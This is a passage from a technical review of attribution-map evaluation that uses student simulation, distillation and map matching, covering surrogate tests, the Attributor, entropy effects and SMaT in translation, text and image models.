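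| Prediction difference | 5.4 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Gradient norm | 15.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Attention | 17.0 | 41.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient × input | 197.4 | 163.7 | 263.5 |

The same order appeared on three smaller datasets and, in a test on German, at every value of k.

Training the surrogate is essential. Li and colleagues also tried a method without a surrogate, in which they gave the selected words to the teacher itself and masked the rest. On a smaller German dataset, this method gave a perplexity of 54.3 for prediction difference, compared with 5.5 for the best surrogate. The teacher had never seen such fragments in training, which is the same problem that affects deletion tests. The ranking was also less stable. When they repeatedly drew new test sets of the same size from the Chinese data, the masked teacher reproduced the original ranking only 75% of the time, while the trained surrogates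 always did.

Attention ranks below gradient norm in this test, but in 2026 it beat gradient norm by at least 8.8 points whenever the experimenters multiplied the encoder's attention by the maps. The number of selected words, k, does not seem to explain the difference, since changing it did not change the ranking. Injecting maps into attention may favour maps made from attention, an advantage they don't have with the surrogates, which receive the selected words as ordinary input. The teachers and datasets also differ, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

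The 2026 comparison did not include prediction difference, the 2020 winner. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out most methods that alter the input because running them on hundreds of thousands of sentences takes too long. The closest method they tested was value zeroing, which works inside the network.

The surrogate test has a milder version of the alignment problem. A surrogate that receives "Hund" can predict "dog" whether or not the teacher relied on "Hund". Li and colleagues also compared the methods with human word alignments, using alignment error rate, which is lower when a method links the same words as the annotators did.

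| Method | German | Chinese, large dataset | Chinese, small dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 34.1 | 32.7 | 50.6 |
| Gradient norm | 48.1 | 49.3 | 52.9 |
| Attention | 48.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient × input | 73.5 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

Ranking the methods by alignment error gives the same order as the surrogate test, except on the large Chinese dataset, where attention and gradient norm swap places. Li and colleagues regard only the surrogate test as objective, because alignment error depends on human judgement. But the two rankings would also match closely if surrogates mainly benefited from being given the aligned word. Training a surrogate on words selected by fast-align would test this.

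Between 5% and 9% of the English words in these datasets have no aligned source word, such as those in "as a result of" in one Chinese example. The surrogate test includes these words, but alignment error rate leaves them out. Comparing methods on these words alone would show whether the methods rank the same when there is no alignment to exploit.

Li and colleagues suggest that prediction difference also succeeds because it selects words more regularly. They counted the distinct combinations of selected words and predicted word in a German dataset. Prediction difference produced 1.62 million, attention 1.97 million and gradient × input 2.62 million. With fewer distinct combinations, each one recurs more often and is easier for a surrogate to learn.

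## Does it matter whether a model can reproduce the maps?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspected that attention and value zeroing helped their students most because these maps resemble patterns that a transformer can produce itself. They reasoned that a student should be able to use an injected pattern if it can form that pattern in its own attention. To test this, they trained a separate transformer, the Attributor, to reproduce each method's maps, and checked whether the methods it reproduced best were also the ones that raised BLEU most.

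Other researchers train networks to predict maps to save computation. *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (2021) describes networks that predict an integrated gradients map in one pass, without the many gradient calculations of the original method. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) warn that such copies can be inaccurate and misleading, and propose a way to detect and improve the bad ones. They blame a poor copy on the network that made it, whereas Nourbakhsh and colleagues treat ease of copying as a property of the attribution method.

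### How the Attributor predicts a map

The Attributor receives a source sentence and its English translation, but no weights or internal values from the teacher. An encoder with three layers of eight attention heads turns the source words into vectors. A three-layer decoder does the same for the English words, and at each position it can use only the English words up to that point.

A modified cross-attention layer then compares the two sets of vectors. For English word t, head h gives the source words the raw scores

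sₜ,ₕ = qₜ,ₕ Kₕᵀ / √d

where qₜ,ₕ is a vector computed from the English word, Kₕ contains one vector for each source word, and d is the length of these vectors. An ordinary transformer would turn the scores into proportions and use them to mix information from the source words. The Attributor instead combines the scores of its heads and outputs the proportions themselves:

âₜ = softmax(Σₕ pₜ,ₕ sₜ,ₕ)

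The weights pₜ,ₕ add up to 1. A small network computes them from the English word's vector, so the Attributor can weight the heads differently for different words. Each âₜ is one column of the predicted map.

The experimenters rescaled each column of the teacher's map to add up to 1 and trained the Attributor to minimise the average of KL(aₜ ‖ âₜ), where aₜ is the teacher's column. They did this for Marian-MT's and mBART's maps of human translations and for Marian-MT's maps of its own translations.

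### Scoring the three most important words

Two further scores consider only the top three source words for each English word. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, had pointed to a few high-scoring source words as the likely carriers of most of the useful information. Overlap@3 is the share of the teacher's top three that are also in the Attributor's top three:

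Overlap@3 = |Top₃(aₜ) ∩ Top₃(âₜ)| / 3

The other score, tau@3, takes the three words that the teacher's map ranks highest and computes Kendall's tau between the teacher's map's ordering of them and the Attributor's map's ordering. Here is an invented column for a source sentence of eight words.

| Source word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
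| Attributor | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The teacher's top three are words 1, 4 and 5, and the Attributor's are 1, 5 and 7. They share two words, so Overlap@3 is 2/3. Both maps rank the teacher's three words in the order 1, 5, 4, so tau@3 is 1, even though the Attributor wrongly puts word 7 ahead of word 4. If the Attributor swapped its scores for words 1 and 5, tau@3 would drop to 1/3 and Overlap@3 would not change.

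Guessing gives an average tau@3 of zero, but its average Overlap@3 falls as the source sentence gets longer, from 0.3 for ten words to 0.1 for thirty.

### The correlation with BLEU

Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated how strongly these scores correlate with the students' BLEU across the eight methods. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's correlation does the same for their ranks. The ranges cover three source languages and the four ways of injecting a map.

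| Measure of reproduction | Pearson's r with BLEU | Spearman's correlation with BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap@3 | 0.88 to 0.97 | typically 0.65 to 0.85 |
| tau@3 | 0.74 to 0.95 | typically 0.65 to 0.85 |
| KL | 0.27 to 0.56 | −0.26 to 0.11 |

For French with multiplication, BLEU and tau@3 rank the methods in the same order. The researchers report the same trend for mBART's maps and for Marian-MT's own translations. They conclude that "the student benefits from what it can imitate".

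The positive values of r in the KL row are odd. A low KL means a close copy, so methods whose maps the Attributor copied less closely tended to give higher BLEU, even though the Attributor was trained to minimise KL. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute this largely to outliers such as value zeroing, which has a very high KL but large BLEU gains. They infer that a close match on the top few words predicts BLEU gains much better than a close match on the whole map.

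### How entropy affects the scores

Part of the difference between KL and Overlap@3 may come from how concentrated the maps are. The entropy of a column is

H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the share of source word i. Entropy is 0 bits if one word has the entire share, 2 bits if four words share it equally and 4.9 bits if thirty do. The three methods that help students most have the lowest entropy. For mBART, the gradient-based maps have higher entropy than for Marian-MT, perhaps because gradients become less sharp on their way back through a deeper model.

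An Attributor that gives every source word an equal share has learned nothing, but its KL is still low when the teacher's column is nearly flat. Its KL is the entropy of an even spread minus the entropy of the teacher's column. In the example above, equal shares give a KL of 0.79 bits, compared with 0.16 bits for the Attributor's much better prediction. If the teacher's column were instead 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 and five entries of 0.12, equal shares would give a KL of only 0.002 bits. Comparing methods by KL therefore penalises those with concentrated maps, which may explain value zeroing's high KL.

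Overlap@3 tends to be higher for concentrated maps. In the nearly flat column, an error of 0.02 on one word is enough to change the top three. In the column from the table, the third word is 0.10 ahead of the fourth, so small errors don't change the top three. Concentration stops helping if one word has almost the entire share, because tiny differences then decide second and third place. Concentrated maps also raise BLEU more, so Overlap@3 and BLEU could correlate even if ease of copying made no difference to the student.

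Random noise could have a similar effect. GradientSHAP uses random points and baselines, so two runs on the same sentence can produce different maps. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) found that a network trained on noisy attributions can learn to estimate the noise-free values accurately. An Attributor that learned to predict GradientSHAP's average map in this way could still score badly against any single noisy map. The noise would also hurt the student, which receives the noisy map. The overlap between the maps from two runs of GradientSHAP would indicate how much the noise limits the Attributor's score.

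### Eight methods are few

Each correlation is based on only eight points. If the methods were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.46 to 0.98 for an r of 0.88, and 0.07 to 0.95 for an r of 0.74. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because several of the methods are variations on the same gradient formula. The twelve combinations of language and operator are also not independent tests, because all four operators share the same Attributor scores.

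Attention and value zeroing also score far above the other six methods. On French with multiplication, they lead by at least 12 BLEU points, while the other six lie within 9 points of each other. A few outliers can produce a high r on their own. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) gives an example from research on automatic measures of translation quality. Across 22 English–German translation systems, one measure had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, but the correlation fell to −0.01 when two outlying systems were removed.

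Spearman's correlation is less sensitive to outliers, and it is lower here. With eight items, two unrelated rankings have a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative, about 5% of the time, so values near 0.65 could easily arise by chance. The values near 0.85 are harder to attribute to chance, but anything else that sets attention and value zeroing apart, such as averaging over all layers, would also correlate with BLEU.

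### A constant map is easy to reproduce

A method could give the last three source words scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for every English word in every sentence. The Attributor would soon learn to reproduce these maps, with an Overlap@3 and a tau@3 of 1 and a KL close to zero. But the maps would contain no information about the teacher or the translation, except the translation's length.

mBART's attention maps, with their high score for the last source token in every column, come close to this. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that the Attributor reproduces them more accurately than any others. Yet adding them to the German student's attention lowered BLEU by 1.1 points, which puts attention sixth of the eight methods. Adding value zeroing maps raised BLEU by 17.3 points.

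Attention maps came second with multiplication, which lets the student use the small scores on tokens other than the last. The dominant score on the last token makes the maps easy to reproduce, but it isn't what helps the student.

That dominant score may also misrepresent the teacher. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attention head multiplies each weight by a vector, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. The paper found that in BERT, full stops, commas and the separator markers between passages receive large weights but contribute little. For the separator markers, weight and vector length had a Spearman correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

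mBART may treat its last source token in the same way, especially if the token is an end-of-sentence marker. The attention map would then be easy to reproduce but wrong about what the teacher uses. Value zeroing should largely avoid this error, because removing a vector that is already short changes little. This could be why it beat attention for mBART in every language and with every operator.

### What the Attributor knows and the student does not

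The Attributor sees both the source sentence and its translation. The student sees the source and the map, and has to produce the translation. A map can therefore inform the student about the translation only if it contains something that the source does not already reveal. Information theory expresses this amount as a difference:

I(map; translation | source) = H(map | source) − H(map | source, translation)

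H(map | source) is the uncertainty about the map once the source is known, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains once the translation is known too. The Attributor's success indicates only that the last term is small.

The student learns nothing from a constant map, because both terms are zero, or from a map of pure noise, because both terms are large but equal. A map that traces the word alignment gives the student a lot of information, because it is hard to predict from the source alone but easy to predict with the translation.

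A second Attributor could measure the missing term. It would receive the source sentence and the position of each English word, but not the words. If the gains come from what the maps reveal about the English words, the difference between the two Attributors' scores should predict BLEU better than Overlap@3 does. mBART's attention maps would no longer stand out, because both Attributors would find the last token.

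### Simple, suited to attention, or faithful

A method's maps may be easy to reproduce because they are simple, because they suit attention mechanisms, or because they accurately reflect regularities in the teacher. These explanations can all be true, but testing each one requires different experiments.

Controlling for the simplicity of the maps calls for a baseline like the one Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Probes are small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from another model's internal vectors. A powerful probe can score well by memorising, so Hewitt and Liang also train it on a control task with random labels and subtract that score from its score on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to labels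 that depend partly on position by shuffling the labels only among vectors from the same position.

The equivalent for maps would be to shuffle them among sentence pairs with the same lengths and train a new Attributor on the result. Its Overlap@3 would show how much overlap an Attributor can reach from position alone. For mBART's attention maps, the overlap would probably be high, because the last token would still have the highest score after the shuffle.

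The experiment's design suits attention maps because the Attributor produces its maps with the same operation that produces attention weights. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose this design so that the Attributor would resemble the student. A test of this explanation would replace attention both in predicting the maps and in passing their information to the student. A BiLSTM could predict the maps by scoring each pair of words with a small network, and the student could receive selected words as ordinary input, as in the surrogate test of Li and colleagues. Attention ranked below gradient norm on most datasets in that test, so it may lose its advantage under these changes.

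Measuring a map's faithfulness requires a test on the teacher itself. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) remove random sets of words or sentences from a language model's input. For each removal, they record the probability of the model's original output and add up the map's scores for the parts that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the recorded probabilities, so a high score means the map predicts the effects of deletions well.

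Their own method, AT2, learns from such deletions how much to rely on each attention head. The score of part i is

τᵢ = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ,ᵢ

where Aₕ,ᵢ is the attention that head h gives to part i, and θₕ is the learned coefficient for that head. Once the coefficients are known, a new map needs no further deletions. AT2 performs about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every input, even in cases where simply averaging the heads is quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar approach to images, using attention from every head to predict the effect of blocking a region.

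The attention maps in the translation experiments are averages over 48 heads for Marian-MT and 144 for mBART. Researchers could adapt AT2 to these teachers, then train some students on its maps and others on the averages. Both kinds of map are sums of the same attention weights, so they may be about equally easy to reproduce, although the researchers would have to check this and match the maps' entropy. If AT2's maps predicted the effects of deletions better and also raised BLEU more, ease of copying could not explain the larger gain. If they predicted those effects better but gave the same BLEU, the student's score would not reflect an improvement in faithfulness, at least as far as deletions can measure it.

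## Does a student that agrees with the teacher also share its maps?

The Attributor of Nourbakhsh and colleagues predicts the teacher's maps as its output. A student also has its own maps, which researchers can compute by running the attribution method on the student instead of the teacher. The method determines whether a student that has learned to do what the teacher does must also have the same maps.

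### Equal functions and equal maps

Suppose two image classifiers give the same numerical output for every image, including random noise. The gradient at an image depends only on the outputs for that image and its close neighbours, so the two gradient maps are identical, however different the networks are inside. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a line from a baseline to the image, so its maps are also identical if the baseline is the same. LIME uses only the outputs for altered inputs, so it produces the same map if it draws the same alterations. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) gives a simple example of two such networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not the function or its gradients.

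Two models with the same outputs can still have different attention maps. If two words have the same value vector, a transformer can shift attention from one to the other without changing the attention layer's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found this in trained LSTMs, which had nearly the same outputs but very different attention weights. For this reason, Wu, Chen and colleagues argue in *AD-KD* (2023) that even an optimal student need not share its teacher's attention.

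GradCAM also looks inside the network. It takes the channels F_c of a late layer, each of which is a small grid of values, and computes

map = max(0, Σ_c α_c F_c)

where α_c is the average gradient of the output with respect to channel c. A network could add 5 to every value in one channel and cancel the effect in the next layer. Its outputs would not change, but the sum in the formula would shift by 5α_c everywhere.

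If two image classifiers have different gradient maps, they must give different outputs for some image, though that image may not be in the test set. If only their attention or GradCAM maps differ, their outputs may match on every image.

Two language models can agree on every possible text and still have different gradient maps. A gradient measures how a model's output changes when a word's vector shifts slightly, but no text contains the shifted vector. The two models' LIME maps would be the same, because LIME deletes whole words and so only tests real texts.

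### Why agreement on a test set is not enough

Real students match their teachers only approximately, and researchers check the match on a limited set of inputs. Suppose the teacher computes f(x) = x, the student computes g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), and both label an input "positive" if the output is above zero. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01. Between −1 and 1, their labels can differ only for inputs within 0.01 of zero, which make up 1% of the range. But the teacher's gradient is 1 everywhere, while the student's is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11.

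Integrated gradients removes this ripple when there is only one input, because the score must equal the change in the output, but it can fail when there are two. If the teacher computes x₁ + x₂ and the student computes x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)), then at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the teacher's scores are 1 and 1, and the student's are 11 and −9. Both pairs add up to 2, the change in each model's output. LIME's scores would barely change, because LIME fits the outputs, which differ by at most 0.01.

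Learning from the teacher's numerical outputs constrains the student's maps more than learning from its labels. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a linear teacher that has m inputs. Many sets of weights can produce the right labels, but the teacher's numerical outputs for m + 1 suitable examples determine its weights completely. Neural networks are far more flexible, so a limited number of outputs leaves more room for different gradients. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues more generally that a student can match its teacher on one measured quantity but not on others.

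### Attention transfer and Jacobian matching

Researchers began to train students to match their teachers' maps before anyone used students to judge attribution methods. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, did this with convolutional networks. Their "attention" is not the transformer kind. At each position in a layer, they add up the squared values of all the channels, so the map shows where the layer is most active. With Q for such a map written as one long list, the student minimises

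L_labels + (β/2) Σⱼ ‖ Q_S,ⱼ/‖Q_S,ⱼ‖ − Q_T,ⱼ/‖Q_T,ⱼ‖ ‖

where L_labels is the usual loss on the true labels, S and T stand for student and teacher, and j runs over the matched layers. Dividing each map by its length means that only the pattern counts. They also proposed a version that matches gradients with respect to the image.

On CIFAR10, matching the activity maps lowered the student's error by 0.45 to 0.84 points in four teacher-student pairs. Adding the maps to ordinary distillation lowered it further in three of the four. These errors are measured against the true labels, so they don't show whether the student became more like its teacher. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues later measured agreement on the full ImageNet dataset. A student trained with attention transfer agreed with its teacher on 74.9% of images, compared with 76.8% for a student trained without a teacher. With a shorter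 training schedule, attention transfer reached 78.3%, so the result depends on the training recipe.

Srinivas and Fleuret worked out what a student gains from matching gradients. The Jacobian in their title is the table of gradients of every output with respect to every input. Take a single output and add random noise ξ, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each part of the input. If both networks are close to linear over the range of the noise, then

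T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ) ≈ [T(x) − S(x)] + [∇T(x) − ∇S(x)] · ξ

Squaring this and averaging over the noise removes the cross term, which leaves

E[(T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ))²] ≈ (T(x) − S(x))² + σ²‖∇T(x) − ∇S(x)‖²

The first term on the right is the ordinary distillation loss, and the second is the penalty for differing gradients. Matching gradients is therefore nearly the same as training on the teacher's outputs for many noisy copies of each input. A gradient map helps the student because it contains information about the teacher's outputs the student hasn't seen.

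The equivalence fails when the functions are not close to linear. In the ripple example, the gradients at x = 0 differ by 10. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives an average squared difference of 1, but the true value cannot exceed 0.0001.

### What ordinary distillation passes on

Distillation often makes a student's attribution maps more like its teacher's, even when the training objective doesn't include the maps. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher, a distilled student and an independent student on ImageNet, then computed GradCAM maps for 5,000 test images. In two pairs of convolutional networks, the teacher's map was closer to the distilled student's than to the independent student's on more than half of the images. This held for all three distillation methods they tried, including the ordinary one that matches only output probabilities.

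They also used adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to make a network misclassify them. The changes follow the gradients of the network under attack, so they are more likely to fool another network if its gradients are similar. *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (2020) formally relates the success of such transferred attacks to the distance between the two models' gradients. The table shows what percentage of the images that fooled the teacher also fooled the student.

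| Teacher and student | Independent student | Student distilled on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ResNet18 | 44.2 | 52.0 |
| VGG19, VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 |
| VGG19, ResNet18 | 36.2 | 43.0 |
| Vision transformer, ResNet18 | 21.9 | 21.6 |

Distillation made students of convolutional teachers more vulnerable to their own teacher's adversarial images. Ojha and colleagues also attacked the VGG11 students with images designed for an unrelated network, which fooled the two students at almost equal rates (69.0% and 70.5%). The extra vulnerability therefore seems to come from the teacher, which suggests distillation brought the student's gradients closer to the teacher's. Distillation from a transformer to a convolutional network had no such effect.

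Agreement on the usual test images hardly reflected these changes. For VGG19 and ResNet18, distillation raised agreement from 75.6% to 77.2% on those images, but from about 13% to 31% on images reduced to silhouettes, which neither network had seen in training.

In a newer experiment, *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled ResNet-152 into ResNet-34 with five settings. The share of the GradCAM map that fell on the object rose slightly in some settings, but for Guided GradCAM, a sharper variant, it fell by roughly 8% or more in all five. This seems to show that distillation passes on coarse maps better than fine ones. However, they compared the student's maps with outlines drawn by people, not with the teacher's maps, so a student could score worse by becoming more like a teacher that relies on the background.

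### What matching the maps adds

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, whose ImageNet results came up earlier, add a map term to the ordinary distillation loss:

L = L_outputs + λ [1 − cos(E_T, E_S)]

Here E_T and E_S are the teacher's and student's maps for the category the teacher predicts, and cos is their cosine similarity. With the full ImageNet dataset, matching GradCAM maps raised agreement by only 0.4 points and did not improve accuracy.

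The benefit was much larger when the test images differed systematically from the training images. In the Waterbirds dataset, every training photo shows a land bird on land or a water bird on water, so a student can succeed by looking only at the background. The teacher had learned to look at the bird, with guidance from human annotations. The test images reversed the backgrounds, and the teacher classified 61.2% of them correctly. The students' results were as follows.

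| Student | Agreement, outputs only | Agreement, outputs and maps | Accuracy, outputs only | Accuracy, outputs and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 55.5 | 64.4 | 20.5 | 32.2 |
| EfficientNet | 59.0 | 68.7 | 27.5 | 37.8 |
| MobileNet | 57.0 | 68.2 | 22.3 | 36.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 57.1 | 68.6 | 23.1 | 37.0 |

Agreement includes shared mistakes. A student that always followed the background would be wrong on every image and still agree with the teacher on 38.8% of them. Because there are only two categories, the accuracies show how much of the agreement comes from shared mistakes. For ConvNeXt without maps, student and teacher were both right on 18.6% of images and both wrong on 36.9%. With maps, they were both right on 28.9% and both wrong on 35.5%, so the whole increase in agreement came from images that both classified correctly. This is good evidence that the student learned from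 the maps to use the bird more, although the researchers chose between versions of each model using a validation set that included some reversed images.

Another of their experiments separates what a student learns from the teacher's outputs from what it learns from the teacher's maps. They used two teachers that they had trained in earlier work to have different kinds of maps. The first teacher's maps had most of their weight inside a box that people had drawn around the object, while the second teacher's maps covered the box more evenly. All the networks were B-cos models, whose design reduces the calculation for each image to a single set of weights that serves as the map.

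| Measure | First and second teacher | Their students, outputs only | Their students, outputs and maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight inside the box | 75.7 and 65.0 | 60.1 and 58.9 | 71.1 and 60.3 |
| Overlap with the box | 21.3 and 49.7 | 31.6 and 35.7 | 24.8 and 45.7 |

A student without a teacher scored 50.0 on the first measure and 29.0 on the second. Ordinary distillation moved both students' maps towards the box but passed on little of the difference between the teachers. The teachers differed by 10.7 points in the weight inside the box, and their students by only 1.2. With map matching, the students differed by 10.8. Matching also raised classification F1 by 7.5 points for the first teacher's student and 2.1 for the second's.

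Results with language models are harder to interpret because they report only task scores, which don't show how often the student agrees with the teacher. Wu and colleagues distilled BERT-base into a student with half as many layers, and penalised differences between the two models' maps for every possible category. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the student's average score on the development sets rose from 81.6 with ordinary distillation to 83.4, close to the teacher's 84.1. On the test sets, it rose from 78.6 to 79.6. On one task, the student scored 70.9 and the teacher 69.7, so they must have disagreed on at least 1.2% of the development examples.

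Wu and colleagues call their maps integrated gradients, but in the main experiments they approximate the integral with a single step. Their formula uses only the gradient at the input, multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline. This is essentially gradient × input, and it has the same problem in regions where the output has levelled off. With up to eight steps, the scores fluctuated but did not clearly improve. The gain is therefore not evidence that integrated gradients is better than gradient × input.

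They did not try other attribution methods, but they list an average score of 81.7 for TinyBERT, a distillation method that matches attention matrices. That is only 0.1 above ordinary distillation, whereas Pruthi and colleagues found attention maps the most useful of seven kinds. The two results need not conflict, because TinyBERT's score measures task performance and comes from another paper, and the method matches whole attention matrices.

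Map matching can also help when the output isn't a category. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *XD-RCDepth*, trained a small network to estimate distances from a camera and radar. Matching a larger network's GradCAM maps by cosine similarity cut the average error against measured distances from 2.232 to 2.114 metres. The paper shows the similarity of the maps only in pictures. Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, report that distillation with explanations that score groups of features performs better than ordinary distillation.

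### Useful for training, but not necessarily a good map

An inaccurate map can be a useful training signal. To save computation, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried "frozen" maps, which they computed once per image and then cropped or flipped along with it, so the maps did not describe how the teacher responds to the cropped image. With 50 images per category, frozen maps still raised agreement by 6.0 points, compared with 8.8 for maps computed afresh. When an image shifted by a few pixels, the maps of a vision transformer trained with frozen maps also shifted with it almost perfectly, unlike its teacher's.

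Close similarity between a student's and a teacher's maps also doesn't show that the attribution method is good, since a method that always produced the same map would give a match for any two networks. The independent student in Ojha and colleagues' experiment controls for this, because its map would then match the teacher's as well as the distilled student's does. But even if the distilled student's map matches better, this shows only that the map depends on something distillation passes on, which may not be what mattered to the output.

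Ranking methods by how much matching their maps raises agreement would be more informative, but the closest comparison covers two nearly identical methods. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues replaced CAM with GradCAM in a student's training. CAM is an older version of GradCAM that differs mainly in keeping negative values. With 50 images per category, agreement was 59.3% with CAM and 59.2% with GradCAM.

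Their other changes show how easily such a ranking could go wrong. They started from an existing method that reduces CAM maps to a 2 × 2 grid, which gave 34.5% agreement. Switching to the full 7 × 7 maps also weakened the map term about twelvefold, because the loss averages over all positions, and agreement fell to 25.9%. Once they corrected the term's weight, agreement rose to 37.3%. Without this correction, the more detailed maps would have seemed worse. Any comparison of attribution methods would need to tune this weight separately for each method.

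It would also need controls. Neither Parchami-Araghi and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues trained a student to match random maps or maps from an independent network as accurate as the teacher. If the independent network's maps raised agreement with the teacher as much as the teacher's own maps did, the student would be learning about the task rather than about its particular teacher.

For gradients and LIME, an even more direct control is to train a student on the extra teacher outputs that the maps summarise, without any maps. Matching gradients is nearly equivalent to training on the teacher's outputs for noisy inputs, and LIME calculates its scores from the teacher's outputs for texts with words deleted. If this student agreed with the teacher as often as one trained to match the maps, the maps' benefit would come from the extra outputs, not from how each method turns them into scores.

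## What happens when explanations are trained to raise the student's score?

The student scores used to rank attribution methods can also be used to train them. Fernandes and colleagues do this with Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), which adjusts an attribution method to maximize the score of a student trained with its maps. In education research, "scaffolding" means the support a teacher gives a learner.

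### Two nested training problems

SMaT adds an explainer with adjustable parameters φ, which turns the teacher's internal values into a map. The student has parameters θ, and training it is the inner problem:

θ*(φ) = argmin_θ Σ [L_sim(θ) + β L_map(θ, φ)]

L_sim measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. L_map is the KL divergence between the teacher's map and a map made from the student's own attention, and β sets how much the maps count. The outer problem is to find the explainer whose student does best on other inputs, for which it gets no maps:

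φ* = argmin_φ Σ L_sim(θ*(φ))

The outer problem uses the loss instead of simulation accuracy because accuracy changes only when an output flips, which makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. The teacher stays fixed, so SMaT cannot raise the score by making the teacher easier to predict.

### One step at a time

Solving this exactly would mean training a student to the end, changing φ slightly and starting again. Differentiating through the whole of the student's training would also be too expensive. Fernandes and colleagues therefore train student and explainer side by side and never reset the student. In each round, the student takes one ordinary training step. From its new parameters they calculate a further, look-ahead step:

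θ′(φ) = θ − η ∇_θ [L_sim(θ) + β L_map(θ, φ)]

where η is the step size. They work out how the student's loss on the other inputs would change with φ if it took this step, and update φ accordingly. Then they discard the look-ahead step. They found that training was more stable with it.

Only L_map contains φ, so the chain rule gives

∇_φ L_sim(θ′(φ)) = −ηβ ∇_φ [∇_θ L_map(θ, φ) · g]

where g is the gradient of the outer loss at θ′, treated as a constant. This formula differentiates L_map twice, once by θ and once by φ. For a student with 10 million parameters and an explainer with 48, the table of these second derivatives would have 480 million entries. A Hessian-vector product avoids building it. The program first computes the dot product in the brackets, which is a single number, and then differentiates that number with respect to φ.

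The update favours maps that pull the student in a direction that also improves its simulation of the teacher. Suppose the student has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, the map term is ½(θ − φ)² and the outer loss is ½(θ − 3)². The example leaves out the student's own L_sim and sets β to 1 and η to 0.1. If φ is 1, the look-ahead step moves θ to 0.1, where the outer loss falls at a rate of 2.9 per unit of θ. Each unit of φ moves θ by 0.1, so the outer loss falls at a rate of 0.29 per unit of φ, and the update raises φ.

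A student trained to the end would do best with φ = 3. But for a single step from θ = 0, the best value is 30, because the step covers only a tenth of the distance to φ. The best value falls back to 3 as θ approaches 3. The maps that help most early in training can therefore differ from those that help most at the end.

### A learned mix of attention heads

SMaT could in principle train any explainer that has a gradient. Fernandes and colleagues chose a weighted mix of the teacher's attention heads. For each head h, they average the raw attention scores that input part j receives from all L positions:

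s_h,j = (1/L) Σᵢ qᵢ,ₕ · kⱼ,ₕ

Here q and k are the head's query and key vectors. The map is softmax(Σₕ λₕ sₕ), where the coefficients λₕ sum to 1 and are the same for every input. They start out equal, so the explainer begins as plain attention averaged over all heads.

The sparsemax function turns φ into these coefficients by finding the set of proportions closest to φ. For example, it turns (1.0, 0.6, −0.5) into (0.7, 0.3, 0), whereas softmax would give (0.53, 0.35, 0.12). Sparsemax can therefore drop heads, and only a small subset remained active in each task.

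Students did much better with sparsemax than with softmax. In the translation task described below, with 4,200 examples, their correlation with the teacher was 0.863 with sparsemax and 0.744 with softmax. Students without maps reached 0.772, so training the explainer to raise the score did not guarantee an improvement. Softmax also hurt students that learned from plain averaged attention. The teacher maps in that case need no learned coefficients, so part of the harm must have come from the similar mix that produces the student's map.

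### Simulation scores

The film-review teacher was the ELECTRA model mentioned earlier, which has 48 attention heads and was 91% accurate on the students' test set. The image teacher was a vision transformer with 89% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. In the third task, XLM-R, a multilingual transformer with 144 heads, rated the quality of machine translations in six language pairs. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with those of human experts.

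The table gives the median score of five students in each setting. Scores are simulation accuracy for the first two tasks and correlation with the teacher's ratings for the third. The fixed maps were gradient norm, gradient × input, integrated gradients, and attention averaged over all heads or only those in the last layer.

| Task | Training examples | No maps | Best fixed maps | SMaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
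| Film reviews | 500 | 81.7 | 84.8 (gradient × input) | 91.5 |
| | 1,000 | 83.4 | 85.7 (attention, all layers) | 92.6 |
| | 2,000 | 84.8 | 91.5 (attention, last layer) | 92.8 |
| Images | 2,250 | 81.2 | 82.5 (attention, all layers) | 83.1 |
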